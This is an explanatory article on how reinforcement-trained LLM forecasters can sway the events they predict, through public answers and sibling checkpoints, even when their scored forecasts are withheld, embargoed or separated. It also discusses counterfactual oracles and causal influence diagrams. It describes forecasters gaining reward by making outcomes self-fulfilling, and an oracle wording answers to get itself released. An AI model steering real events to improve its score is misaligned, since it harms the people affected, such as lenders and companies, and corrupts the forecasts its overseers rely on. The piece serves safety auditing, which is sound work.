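# How AI forecasters can still affect outcomes when their scored forecasts are hidden

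## How forecasters are trained on real outcomes, and what the three safeguards do

Language-model forecasting uses large language models to estimate how likely a future event is, for example whether a central bank will cut its interest rate in June. The model receives a question and some evidence and returns a probability. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models for this task by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a program assigns the answer a numerical reward, and an update to the model's weights makes well-rewarded answers more likely. To determine the reward, developers wait until the event has happened or failed to happen, then grade the probability against the result.

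This kind of grading can reward a forecast for influencing the event if people read it beforehand. If depositors read that a bank will probably fail, some of them withdraw their money, which makes failure more likely and can improve the forecast's grade. Developers who do not want to reward this can hide the graded forecasts, delay their release, or offer the public a different copy of the model from the one in training. These measures cover only particular forecasts or a particular copy. The same model, or a close relative, may still answer the same question for other people, and those answers can affect the event.

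### From question to weight update

In most published systems, a training step begins with a yes-or-no question that has a resolution date. The model gets the question along with research material or tools for finding it. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability p, which is the scored forecast. Once the outcome y is known (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), a program computes the Brier score, (p − y)². Lower is better, so the reward is usually the negative of the score. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

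The Brier score rewards honesty, in a precise sense. If the event has true probability q, the expected score of a report p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster who wants the best expected score reports the true probability. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. The second term measures how uncertain the event is, and no choice of p can reduce it unless the forecast affects q, which happens when people read the forecast and act on it.

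A policy-gradient method uses the reward to adjust the model's weights so that outputs with above-average reward become more likely. Most forecasting work uses a variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several forecasts of one question. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, applied it to a model with 14 billion parameters, sampling four answers per question. Suppose the four answers are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with a mean of −0.30. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives advantages of −0.34, −0.06, +0.14 and +0.26. The update makes the two higher forecasts and the reasoning that led to them more likely, and the two lower forecasts and their reasoning less likely. One outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, since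 0.2 may have been a sound forecast even though the event happened, but the effect of luck averages out over thousands of questions.

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is a mistake in forecasting. With the division and no other guardrails, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of the model's predictions were below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later proved in *ALPHABET* why the division can distort forecasts. The spread of rewards in a group depends on which outcome occurred, so dividing by it gives some outcomes more weight than others, and the update moves the forecast towards a shifted probability instead of the true one.

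Some groups use the log score as the reward instead of the Brier score. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and it is also strictly proper. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic reports that it tried both and found the Brier score more stable in training, possibly because the Brier score is bounded. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several such rewards on one set of 7,076 training questions.

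### Past questions and live ones

Waiting for events is slow, so most groups train on questions that have already resolved. In this past-question pipeline, the developer picks a date when the question was still open, shows the model only material from before that date, and grades the forecast immediately. Turtel and colleagues did this with questions from the prediction market Polymarket, picking a random date for each question between its opening and its scheduled close. They call their training "online", by which they mean a single pass through the questions in chronological order. The term could mislead an auditor, because the outcomes were already in the dataset.

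These groups worry most about leakage, where the model sees something written after the forecast date and so learns the answer. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) freezes a news corpus at each question's cutoff and uses a separate model, which never sees the forecasts, to look up the outcomes. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also relies on an offline news corpus. In two pipelines from October 2026, the model does its own research during training, which requires stricter controls. Ye and colleagues have the model search a dated archive at several points while a question is open, so that one outcome can be used to grade several forecasts. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) lets the model search the web, with a blocklist, a date filter and a second model that checks every result for signs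 of the outcome.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues describe real-world outcomes as "independent of the model". A past-question pipeline guarantees this because the event was over before the model forecast it. In a live pipeline, which trains on questions that are still open when the model answers, independence is an assumption that someone has to make sure holds.

*FutureWorld*, by Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), is the clearest published example of a live pipeline. Every day their system collects candidate events from a pool of 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature on a given day will fall between 84 and 85°F. A resampling step then selects 500 of about 2,000 questions, balancing subject areas and thinning out near-duplicates.

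At 20:00 the model receives the day's 500 questions, all due to resolve the following day. It must run at least one web search before answering, and it forecasts each question four times. The system stores the 2,000 resulting transcripts, each with its searches, reasoning and final probability. At 20:30 the next evening, a program checks the source websites for the answers. Over five observed days, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at that hour, because a website reported late or the event was postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues discard those questions, which leaves roughly 320 questions and 1,300 forecasts a day for training. The program fills in the rewards, GRPO updates the weights, and the system saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of that day's weights.

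The researchers ran this for eight days on each of three small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then tested each model's nine checkpoints, from day 0 to day 8, on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose with training, and the Brier score improved. Two features of the design matter for whether forecasts can influence outcomes: a scored forecast exists for about 24 hours while its event is still open, and the model's search tool can return pages from prediction markets and odds sites, which Han and colleagues chose not to block.

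| Pipeline | Training questions | Evidence | Reward | Event when the model forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 from Polymarket; a second run added 100,000 generated ones | Headlines collected beforehand | Negative Brier score | Over |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 generated from news | News from before the cutoff | Log score | Over |
| Thinking Machines (Mantic) | About 10,000 generated | Research done beforehand | Brier score | Over |
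| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 Polymarket events, at 3,965 event-date points | Model's own search of a dated archive | Negative Brier score, plus a format term | Over |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | Model's own web search, with leak filters | One minus the Brier score | Over |
| Han and colleagues | 500 a day | Model's own web search | Negative Brier score | Still open |

A forecaster can be trained on live questions without being rewarded for outcomes. The company UniPat AI also trains on a daily stream of open questions, but according to Han and colleagues, it bases the reward on how well the reasoning meets a rubric and does not use the outcome.

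### Why a visible forecast can reward itself

Suppose an event has a baseline probability b of 0.5, which is its probability if nobody heard any AI answer about it. The developer publishes the scored forecast p, and people's reactions move the event's probability to 0.5 + 0.6(p − 0.5). A report of 0.5 changes nothing and has an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A report of 1 raises the probability to 0.8 and has an expected score of 0.20. A report of 0 lowers the probability to 0.2 and also has an expected score of 0.20, and the honest report of 0.5 has the worst expected score of all possible reports.

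The forecaster gains because the term q(1 − q) in the expected Brier score shrinks as the event becomes more certain in either direction. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, argues that strictly proper rules in general give higher expected scores when the underlying probabilities are more extreme, so a forecaster with influence can gain by making the world more predictable. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied yes-or-no questions in a model that also allows audits of the forecaster. Strictly proper rules failed to deter manipulation in that model, but Chan constructed a simple class of other rules that does.

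With a weaker public reaction the distortion is smaller, though it rarely disappears. If b is 0.7 and the event's probability moves by only a fifth of the distance from b to the published forecast, the best-scoring report is about 0.77. The event's probability is then about 0.71, so the report is inaccurate even after people react to it. A prediction is called a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs once it is public. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that the reports with the best expected score are generally not fixed points. In the paper's simulations, the error was often greater than 5 to 10%. The paper also shows that, for yes-or-no questions on which the forecast has only bounded influence, a developer can design a scoring rule whose best-scoring reports lie as close to a fixed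 point as desired. No rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes. The pipelines in the table all use the ordinary Brier or log score.

The discussion so far covers only which report would score best. Whether a training set-up steers a model towards such reports depends on which forecasts the update compares.

### Which link each safeguard cuts

The problem is a feedback loop in which the model makes a scored forecast, a reader acts on it, those actions affect the event, and the outcome determines the reward used to update the model's weights. The model, or another copy with the same weights, may also answer a user's question about the same event. No program ever grades this public answer, but it can affect the event just as a scored forecast can.

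Withholding means keeping a scored forecast from everyone who could act on it until the question resolves, including the developer's own staff, and from any software that could act on it. For example, a trading program that bets on the scored forecasts moves a price that other people can see, which in effect makes the forecast public.

An embargo releases the scored forecasts only after a set date or delay. It cuts the same link for a limited time, so its value depends on whether it lasts until the question resolves. If a question resolves in 90 days, a 30-day embargo leaves the forecast 60 days in which to influence the event. A delay of a little over a day would usually be enough for *FutureWorld*'s questions, but it can fail for the third that go unanswered, because some of those events have been postponed and are still open when the embargo ends. Han and colleagues discard these questions,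 so releasing the forecasts would not lead to any reward. However, they name the use of later-arriving answers as future work, and a pipeline that checked again the next day or week would grade forecasts the public had already read. It is safer to release each forecast only after its question resolves.

Checkpoint separation means deploying or publishing a different checkpoint from the one whose forecasts are scored in training. In *FutureWorld*'s terms, users might talk to the day-0 model while the day-5 model makes the evening's scored forecasts. Users' answers then don't come from the exact weights being trained. But separation doesn't hide the scored forecasts, which a developer could still publish. And because both checkpoints come from the same base model, the forecasts users get may well be close to the scored ones.

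A developer can use all three measures together, which keeps the scored forecast hidden and the scored weights in the laboratory. The public answers and the model's disposition still remain. A disposition is a stable tendency to answer a kind of question in a certain way, and the public answers may share it.

### The counterfactual oracle

Withholding as a training method goes back to *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017). In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke were concerned with a more extreme danger than a skewed forecast. They assumed an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that would word its answers to get itself released, and they looked for a reward that would give it no reason to do so.

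With some small probability, an answer from their counterfactual oracle is subject to an "erasure", which means no human ever sees it. In that case, an automated system stores the answer, waits for the real outcome, and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before people read its answer. The oracle is therefore rewarded only for answers nobody reads. It maximizes its expected reward by reporting the expected value of the quantity being forecast, given that nobody reads the answer, and the wording of the answer cannot change that value. For a yes-or-no event, this value is the baseline probability b, provided no other AI answer reaches the public.

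Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an erasure hides the prediction, company number i earns 26 − i. When people see the prediction, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of whatever the network predicted. For example, a company that would earn 6 with the prediction hidden earns 7.8 if people see a prediction of 6. The network learned only from the erased episodes, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on the visible episodes stayed well above zero because it was predicting what the companies would earn if nobody saw its predictions.

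That visible error is a drawback of the design, but training on the visible episodes has a less obvious problem. A network trained that way could also reach zero error, by predicting 10.5 for the company that would have earned 6. The company would then earn 10.5, the sum of 70 per cent of 6 (4.2) and 60 per cent of 10.5 (6.3). The network's accuracy record would be perfect, but its forecast would have partly caused the profit it predicted.

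In machine-learning terms, the counterfactual oracle is online learning on randomly selected hidden episodes. The system keeps learning as new questions arrive. Only an automatic grader sees the scored answers, and they must not influence the outcome. Because the selection is random, a system that cannot tell which answers will be scored has no basis for treating the hidden ones differently, so its behaviour on them is good evidence about the rest. Paul Christiano described the same idea for human oversight in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, where a random subset of cases is labelled for training and the subset is chosen only after the system has answered. A live pipeline could do the same by choosing at random each evening, after the model has forecast, which forecasts to withhold and score and which to publish ungraded.

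The design depends on three conditions that are easy to break. The system must not be able to interfere with the automatic grader. The question must also resolve when the answer is erased, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment without having seen the answer. Finally, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If somebody does, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn, the first oracle's best answer may be a prediction of a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. A careful operator could follow this last rule, but a company whose language model has millions of users can't enforce it, because it doesn't control what they ask.

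Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, avoid the problem with a stricter method called consequence-invariant training. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing its answers cause after deployment can reward it or determine which successors are selected.

### What published pipelines disclose

None of the groups in the table reports using withholding, an embargo or checkpoint separation in training. This matters little for the past-question pipelines, because hiding a forecast of a finished event protects nothing during training. Their papers do use the word "withheld", but always for the opposite precaution of keeping information from the model, which is not a safeguard against influence. Afifi and colleagues withhold the market price, and Turtel and colleagues, in *Future-as-Label*, withhold news from after the cutoff.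 The *Future-as-Label* group, which has released its weights publicly, also writes that it is exploring feedback loops at deployment, which would make its pipeline a live one.

This omission matters more in *FutureWorld*, where the events are still unresolved. Han and colleagues require every question to be safe for public release, but they set no rule for the forecasts. They store the transcripts until grading the next evening, and the paper describes no step that publishes them earlier, so the forecasts may be withheld in practice. An auditor would still need to know who can read the stored transcripts during those 24 hours, and whether anyone outside the project can query the daily checkpoints while their questions are unresolved.

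## Tracing every route from the model to the outcome

To find out how a model can affect an event while its scored forecast stays hidden, an auditor can draw a causal graph of the pipeline. Each node is a variable, such as a forecast or a lender's decision, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Researchers who study AI systems' incentives use a version called a causal influence diagram, which also marks one node as the decision and another as the reward.

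### Drawing the graph

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, give a rule for placing arrows. A path should lead from one node to another if, and only if, somebody who changed the first from outside could change the second by doing so. In a live pipeline, the rule produces these arrows:

| Arrow | What it stands for | Under withholding |
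|---|---|---|
| Facts about the event → scored forecast, public answers, outcome | A company's debts affect the answers a model gives about it and also whether it fails | Remains |
| Weights → scored forecast | The model forecasts the question in training | Remains |
| Weights → public answers | The same weights, or closely related ones, answer people outside the pipeline | Remains |
| Scored forecast → people's actions | Somebody reads the forecast and acts on it | Removed |
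| Public answers → people's actions | Somebody reads an answer and acts on it | Remains |
| People's actions → outcome | Lenders withdraw credit, and the company runs out of cash | Remains |
| Scored forecast, outcome → reward | A program computes the Brier score | Remains |
| Reward → next weights | The training update | Remains |

A causal graph cannot contain loops, so the updated weights get a separate node with a later date. In *FutureWorld*, for example, each day's checkpoint is its own node. The graph for that pipeline also needs an arrow from people's actions to the scored forecast, which is missing from the table. If a trader reads a public answer in the morning and bets on it, the model may find the new market price in its evening search and adjust its forecast. Han and colleagues leave the effect of prediction-market pages on the model's forecasts as an open problem.

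When a pipeline trains a model on questions about past events, the causal graph has no path from the weights being trained to the outcome. An earlier public model may still have influenced the event, and if it did, the graph should include a node for that model too.

Withholding a forecast removes only one route from the model to the outcome. The same weights still shape both the hidden forecast and the model's public answers. If training makes the model more pessimistic about retailers, both become more pessimistic, and users can act on the answers.

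Earlier diagrams of hidden forecasts do not show this path because they contain only one answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws such a diagram for the counterfactual oracle. Hiding the answer cuts its only arrow to the world, so the system has no means of influencing events, though it still has an incentive to. A language model with users can still influence events because its weights also produce the public answers. An auditor therefore can't leave the weights out to simplify the graph. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues point out that some nodes have to stay because they explain why two others are correlated.

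### Influence without incentive

A model has influence over an outcome if the outcome depends on the model. It has an incentive to use that influence if training rewards it for doing so. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove that a graph allows an incentive to control a node if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that node, to the reward.

One example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts change users' opinions, which affect what they click, so the system may gain by making people more predictable. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from users' original preferences. Changes in opinion would then no longer affect the reward, so the system would have no incentive to cause them. The posts could still change opinions as a side effect.

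For a forecasting pipeline, the test's result depends on which node counts as the decision. If the decision is a single hidden forecast, no path leads from it through the outcome to the reward. If the decision is the choice of model weights, there is such a path, because the weights also shape the public answers, which can affect what people do and therefore the outcome. The test can show only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is.

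Removing the incentive to influence an outcome may not make the influence safe. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a training objective that ignores any reward gained through a sensitive part of the world, but they note that the resulting system may still affect that part systematically. Their approach therefore needs the sensitive part to be "stable", meaning unlikely to be harmed by unintended side effects. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable. A retailer that has to renew its loans this month probably isn't, because a careless answer could damage it as much as one calculated to influence it.

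Ordinary errors can also influence outcomes. Bengio and colleagues require only the training process, not the predictor itself, to be consequence-invariant, because asymmetric errors alone can make a predictor fail the condition. If a model overestimates the risk of bankruptcy and lenders rely on its forecasts, it will push some companies towards bankruptcy, whether or not training rewarded the overestimate.

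### How far the outcome moves

The graph shows which routes exist but not how much each one matters. A straight-line model gives a first estimate:

p = b + k(h − b)

Here h is the hidden scored forecast, b is the baseline probability, and p, which stood for the forecast in the earlier formulas, is now the probability of the outcome. The residual influence k is how much p changes per unit change in the model's disposition while the scored forecast stays hidden. The hidden forecast has no effect of its own, but it appears in the formula because the public answers come from the same disposition, so it indicates what people are hearing. As k rises from 0 to 1, p moves from b to h.

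Chan uses the same formula for visible forecasts and calls the effect "drift". Oesterheld and colleagues use an equivalent formula in their simulations. In both papers, people react to the scored forecast itself.

Each route contributes to k through three factors:

k = sum over routes of (reach × response × slope)

Reach is the share of the relevant people who hear the route's answer. Response is how far the outcome's probability would move per unit change in the answer if all of those people heard it. Slope is how far the route's answer moves per unit change in the model's disposition. With a slope of 0.5, a 20-point change in disposition changes the answer by 10 points.

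Suppose the question is whether a retailer will file for bankruptcy by 31 March, and the baseline probability is 0.40. The retailer needs its lenders to renew their loans, and some of them consult AI first. Lenders holding 40% of the debt ask the developer's public assistant. Lenders holding another 20% use credit software built on a sibling checkpoint, which is another checkpoint from the same training run or the same base model. If every lender heard an answer 10 points higher, enough of them would refuse to renew to raise the probability of a filing by 5 points, so the response is 0.5. Both systems share the scored model's disposition fully, which makes both slopes 1. (All these numbers are invented.)

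| Route | Reach | Response | Slope | Contribution to k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public assistant | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Credit software | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | | 0.30 |

Now suppose the model's disposition on this question is 0.80. The pipeline stores a scored forecast of 0.80 and keeps it secret, while the assistant and the credit software also answer 0.80. The probability of bankruptcy becomes

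p = 0.40 + 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.52.

The retailer's risk has risen by 12 points although nobody saw a scored forecast. If the credit software switched to a model whose answers don't depend on this one, k would fall to 0.20 and p to 0.48. If the software kept the sibling checkpoint but the checkpoint's slope were only 0.5, the checkpoint would output 0.60 instead of 0.80, k would be 0.25, and p would be 0.50.

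For a bankruptcy, it makes sense to measure reach in money, as the example does, because one large bank can matter more than fifty small suppliers. A lender who hears the same answer from two systems may react little more than one who hears it once, so counting that lender fully under both routes would overstate k. The formula also assumes that an answer equal to the baseline changes nothing, but a nervous lender might react to any official-looking number. A route whose answers are always 5 points too high shifts the outcome by a constant amount. k does not include this shift because it does not vary with the disposition.

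### Causing an outcome or merely matching it

The shared disposition can make hidden forecasts look more skilful than they are. Suppose a second retailer has the same baseline of 0.40 and the same lenders, but the model's disposition on it is 0.20. Its probability of bankruptcy falls to 0.34, while the first retailer's is 0.52. Over many such pairs, retailers with high hidden forecasts would go bankrupt more often than those with low ones, even though their risks would have been equal without AI answers. An auditor looking only at forecasts and outcomes would wrongly conclude that the model could distinguish strong companies from weak ones.

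A good forecaster produces the same pattern without influencing the outcome, because the facts about a company affect both the forecast and the outcome. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that a predictor can shape events so that they look as if they were drawn from its forecasts, and an observer would mistake it for an excellent predictor that has no effect on the data.

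We can distinguish these explanations by changing one node at a time. If an engineer replaced the first retailer's stored forecast of 0.80 with 0.20, the grade would change but the probability of bankruptcy would stay at 0.52. If the engineer instead changed the public answers to 0.40 and left the stored forecast alone, the probability of bankruptcy would return to 0.40. The hidden forecast therefore correlates with the extra risk but doesn't cause it.

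The same test applies to models from other developers. Two companies may train models on much the same text and get similar answers about the retailer. The second model's answers belong in the first model's k only if changing the first model would change them. Otherwise their slope is zero, even if the two models agree closely.

### Forecasts that remain true once people hear them

Economists were arguing about forecasts that change their own outcomes long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern claimed that this effect made reliable public forecasts of the economy impossible. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in a 1954 paper on prices, and Herbert Simon did so the same year in a paper on elections. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Performative Prediction* (2023) that Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events,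 from public ones, which may affect them. Withholding a forecast is meant to keep it private. This works for the stored number, but the model's disposition to produce that number can still affect events.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it, as long as their reactions are continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. A forecast that equals the outcome it produces is self-consistent, or in Oesterheld and colleagues' term, a fixed point.

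For the retailer, a self-consistent forecast must satisfy

h = 0.40 + 0.3(h − 0.40),

which simplifies to 0.7(h − 0.40) = 0. The only solution is h = 0.40, the baseline. The same is true in the straight-line model for every value of k except 1, at which every forecast is self-consistent. (The forecast with the best expected Brier score is different, at 0.325, if the public answers move with it.)

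Perdomo and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning in 2020. They call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own deployment produces. Repeated retraining can produce such a model. If the model first answers 0.80, the developer observes a rate of 0.52, retrains the model to answer 0.52, deploys it, and observes a rate of 0.436. The next round gives about 0.411. Each round leaves three tenths of the previous distance to 0.40, since k is 0.3. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the general theorem, which in this simple case guarantees convergence as long as k is below 1. The retraining must use outcomes from many similar companies, because whether a single retailer files for bankruptcy doesn't give a rate.

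A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest possible error, because another model might steer events into a state that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error "steering", as opposed to learning. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model collects never contradicts it.

### Where the straight line fails

Real lenders often follow thresholds. Suppose they all ignore the AI's answer until it passes 0.50 and then refuse to renew, which raises the retailer's risk from 0.40 to 0.65. An auditor who compared answers of 0.60 and 0.80 would measure no influence, but comparing 0.49 and 0.51 would show the risk rising by 25 percentage points, which corresponds to a k of 12.5. This retailer also has two self-consistent forecasts, 0.40 and 0.65.

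A threshold can also leave no self-consistent forecast. Suppose a wealthy investor steps in if the public answer passes 0.50, cutting the retailer's risk from 0.60 to 0.30. A forecast of 0.60 then produces a risk of 0.30, and a forecast of 0.30 produces a risk of 0.60. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics of the 1954 result think social reactions are so seldom continuous that the theorem rarely applies.

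Perdomo proves that a forecaster can handle even sudden jumps by randomising. In the investor example, it could forecast just under 0.50 two times in three and just over 0.50 the rest of the time. The average forecast would be about 0.50, and the bankruptcy rate would be two thirds of 0.60 plus one third of 0.30, which is also 0.50. These forecasts are accurate on average but hardly useful to a lender. Perdomo shows that, in extreme cases, a predictor can pass very demanding calibration tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

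Continuous reactions can also produce several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues give a bank-run example with three, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Near 0.6, the reaction is strong enough to amplify small differences. A model that starts slightly above 0.6 and retrains on the results drifts to 0.9, while one that starts slightly below drifts to 0.1. The bank's finances are the same in both cases, so whether a run is likely depends on the model's starting forecast. No single k describes this bank, but a separate k for each range of forecasts would work reasonably well.

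Some forecasts make the predicted outcome less likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe hospital models that predict which patients will return soon after discharge. A high-risk prediction prompts follow-up care, which can prevent the return. The straight-line model represents this effect with a negative k. At k = −0.3, a disposition of 0.80 would lower the retailer's risk to 0.28. It can't represent the effect in Chan's "reversion" model, where a confident forecast in either direction makes the outcome less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks assured. In that model, with a baseline of 0.40, forecasts of 0.20 and 0.80 both raise the probability to about 0.44.

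Positive and negative routes can also cancel out. If the AI's answers lead one group of lenders to withdraw and another to offer a rescue loan, k may be close to zero. An auditor should therefore estimate each route separately before adding the estimates.

### Routes to inspect

For every open question, an auditor can record the reach, response and slope of each route below. An answer counts only if it arrives in time for people to affect the outcome.

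- Stored scored forecasts. List every person and program with access before the question resolves, including staff, contractors and trading software.
- Searches made while forecasting. *FutureWorld*'s model sends its queries to Google through an outside company, so the queries leave the laboratory even when the forecasts don't. Check whether they reveal the model's view, and who can read them.
- Evaluations and benchmarks. Han and colleagues also run a daily benchmark of up to 50 open questions. Check whether anyone publishes a model's answers to such questions before they resolve.
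- Other checkpoints from the same run or base model. Find out which of them outsiders can download or query, and how closely their answers follow the scored model's.
- Models from other developers. Include them if they learned from this model's outputs or can read its public answers.
- Users' questions to the deployed model. Look for indirect versions as well, since a supplier may ask whether to demand payment in advance without ever mentioning bankruptcy.
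- Automated decisions. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank whose model rates an applicant as risky, which leads to a higher interest rate and makes default more likely. A system like this can affect an outcome even if no person reads the prediction.
- Web pages, news reports and market prices that pass on a public answer. Trace them forwards to the people who read them, and back to the forecaster, whose own searches may find them before it makes its next scored forecast.

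## Published checkpoints from the same training run

Checkpoint separation can lower only one of the three factors in a route's contribution to k, the slope. The same lenders still ask the assistant and react to its answers. If the public checkpoint gives almost the same answers as the scored one, the slope stays near 1 and the separation has very little effect.

### Degrees of separation

The table lists the usual choices. "Base model" here means the model that forecasting training starts from, which has normally already had general chat or reasoning training.

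| Public checkpoint | What it shares with the scored model | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Everything | At most the prompt, tools and sampling |
| Yesterday's checkpoint | The base model and all earlier updates | One day of updates |
| Base model without forecasting training | General knowledge and habits of reasoning | Everything learned from graded forecasts |
| Distilled copy (a model trained to imitate the scored one) | The scored model's answers, and often its base model | The exact weights |
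| Next generation | Usually the developer's questions and grading code | Often the base model |

Under *FutureWorld*'s settings, one day of training changes the model very little. Han and colleagues used a learning rate of one in a million and batches of 32. A day's data yields about ten updates if a batch is 32 questions, or forty if it is 32 individual forecasts. With their optimiser, an update usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, so a day usually moves it by at most about 0.00004, while typical weights in such models are around 0.01. Publishing yesterday's checkpoint also only postpones the problem, because tonight's update will reach users tomorrow.

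Small changes in weights can still change some answers, so an auditor has to compare the answers themselves. Han and colleagues collected the data needed for this when they tested all nine checkpoints, but they report only accuracy, Brier score and calibration error, which don't show whether the checkpoints gave similar forecasts. Suppose the first of two events happens and the second does not. A checkpoint that forecasts 0.8 and 0.4 has a mean Brier score of 0.10, and so does one that forecasts 0.6 and 0.2. Both are right on both questions at a threshold of 0.5, yet their forecasts differ by 20 percentage points on each question.

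The Brier scores of two models set a minimum for how much their forecasts differ. The square root of the Brier score is the root-mean-square distance between forecasts and outcomes, so two sets of forecasts on the same questions must be at least as far apart as the difference between those square roots. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, Turtel and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.2472 for the *Future-as-Label* base model and 0.1793 after training. The square roots are 0.497 and 0.423, so the two models' forecasts have a root-mean-square difference of at least 7 percentage points. They may differ by far more. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) found that, in general language modelling, a tiny change to the weights left loss and accuracy close to the original run's, but a sizeable share of predictions came to differ.

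### Evidence from other tasks

None of these forecasting groups reports how closely successive checkpoints agree, so the nearest evidence comes from research on sycophancy. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages. They planted a verdict on a moral question in the conversation, had a user push back, and recorded which questions each model gave way on. They then predicted where the released model Tülu-3 8B would give way. Using its checkpoint from the preceding stage of training removed 85% of the error that remained after accounting for its answers without pressure, while using a sibling trained from the same base by another route removed 19%.

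Huang and Cai also followed nine training recipes stage by stage. OLMo-2 32B formed most of its pattern during reinforcement learning, and some others formed theirs in their last stages. In the remaining recipes, reinforcement learning left the pattern largely unchanged where it followed preference training. The forecasters in *FutureWorld* and *Future-as-Label* also start from models that have finished their general training, so their "base model" is more like the preceding stage in Huang and Cai's study than like a raw pre-trained model. Its answers may therefore be closer to the scored ones than a raw model's would be.

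Two other comparisons point the same way. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested which queries a model could solve before and after training it to judge its own abilities, and the results matched on 95.5% of queries. In *ACLArena* (2026), later training stages hardly changed the words a model had predicted confidently, and most of the change was in words it had been uncertain about. If forecasts behave similarly, checkpoints will differ most on contested questions, where a public answer is also most likely to sway someone.

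Distilled copies can be closer to the scored model than their place in the table suggests. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, measured which hard mathematics problems small models got better at after further training. The gains of two students distilled from one trained model had a correlation of 0.82 with that model's gains, compared with a median of 0.50 for pairs of checkpoints from unrelated groups that shared a base model. Changing the base model made a larger difference. Gains averaged over several runs were highly reproducible within each of two base models, but the correlation between the two was only 0.25.

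Sibling models look more alike in Duan's results than in Huang and Cai's. Duan mostly compared runs that used similar reinforcement learning on mathematics, whereas Huang and Cai compared whole post-training recipes. Forecasting runs from one base model are probably closer to Duan's case, but nobody has tested this.

### What developers have released

*FutureWorld*'s day-0 checkpoints are ordinary open models, two from the Qwen family and one from DeepSeek, so anyone could download an earlier checkpoint of the scored model before the run began.

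Turtel and colleagues released the weights from step 160 of training with their January 2026 paper, *Future-as-Label*. They fine-tuned this checkpoint from Qwen3-32B, and the scores they report are from it. Its training forecasts are dated from July 2024 to January 2025.

Chandak and colleagues released the models, code and data behind their forecaster, OpenForecaster-8B. Featherless' hosting page, *OpenForecaster 8B* (2025), dates the weights to 31 December 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' release record, *OpenForecaster* (2026), dates the code to 6 January 2026 and lists the permissive MIT licence.

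Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind *Future-as-Label*, has also published a separate forecaster with open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. Featherless' *foresight 32B* (2026) dates the weights to 26 February 2026. According to the model card, *Foresight V1 32B*, the model ranked in the top five on one live forecasting benchmark in January and first on another in February. The company already offers a successor, Foresight V3, on its website. The card lists Qwen3-32B as V1's base but no base for V3, so outsiders cannot tell how much the two models share.

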